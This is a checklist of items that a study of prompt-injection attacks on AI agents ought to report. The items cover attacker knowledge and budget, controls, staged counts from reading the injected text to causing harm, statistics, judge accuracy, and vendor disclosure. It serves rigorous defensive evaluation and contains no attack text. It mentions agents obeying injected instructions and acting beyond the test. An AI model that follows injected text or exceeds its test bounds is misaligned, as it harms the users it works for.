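- The model version, settings, tools, permissions and defences, with the dates of the tests.
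- What the attacker knows, can read and can change, where the text enters, and what the attacker wants.
- The budget for developing the attack and the number of attempts on the real target, for every method compared.
- How the researchers chose the cases, which ones the attacker practised on, and which ones they excluded.
- Results for every control, including a plain command with the same number of attempts as the full attack.
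- Separate counts for reading the text, mentioning it in the trace, changing the plan, making the call and causing harm.
- Any evidence that the attack worked through the reasoning, with the edits made to the trace and the effect on the next action.
- The numerator and denominator of every rate, with results for each attacker goal.
- Wilson intervals for single rates, paired comparisons where agents faced the same cases, and an allowance for related cases.
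- The rate for one attempt and for several, with a definition of an attempt and a clear label on any union.
- Absolute differences next to any relative gain.
- The judge's error rates for each agent and attack, measured against human labels or the state of the system.
- How the attacker adapted, how often it failed to produce a usable attack, and how many distinct techniques succeeded.
- The share of runs in which the agent finished the user's task without obeying the attacker, and whether it told the user about the attack.
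- How the researchers isolated the test, and any action that went beyond it.
- Which vendors the researchers told, when they told them, what they withheld from publication, and who can obtain it.
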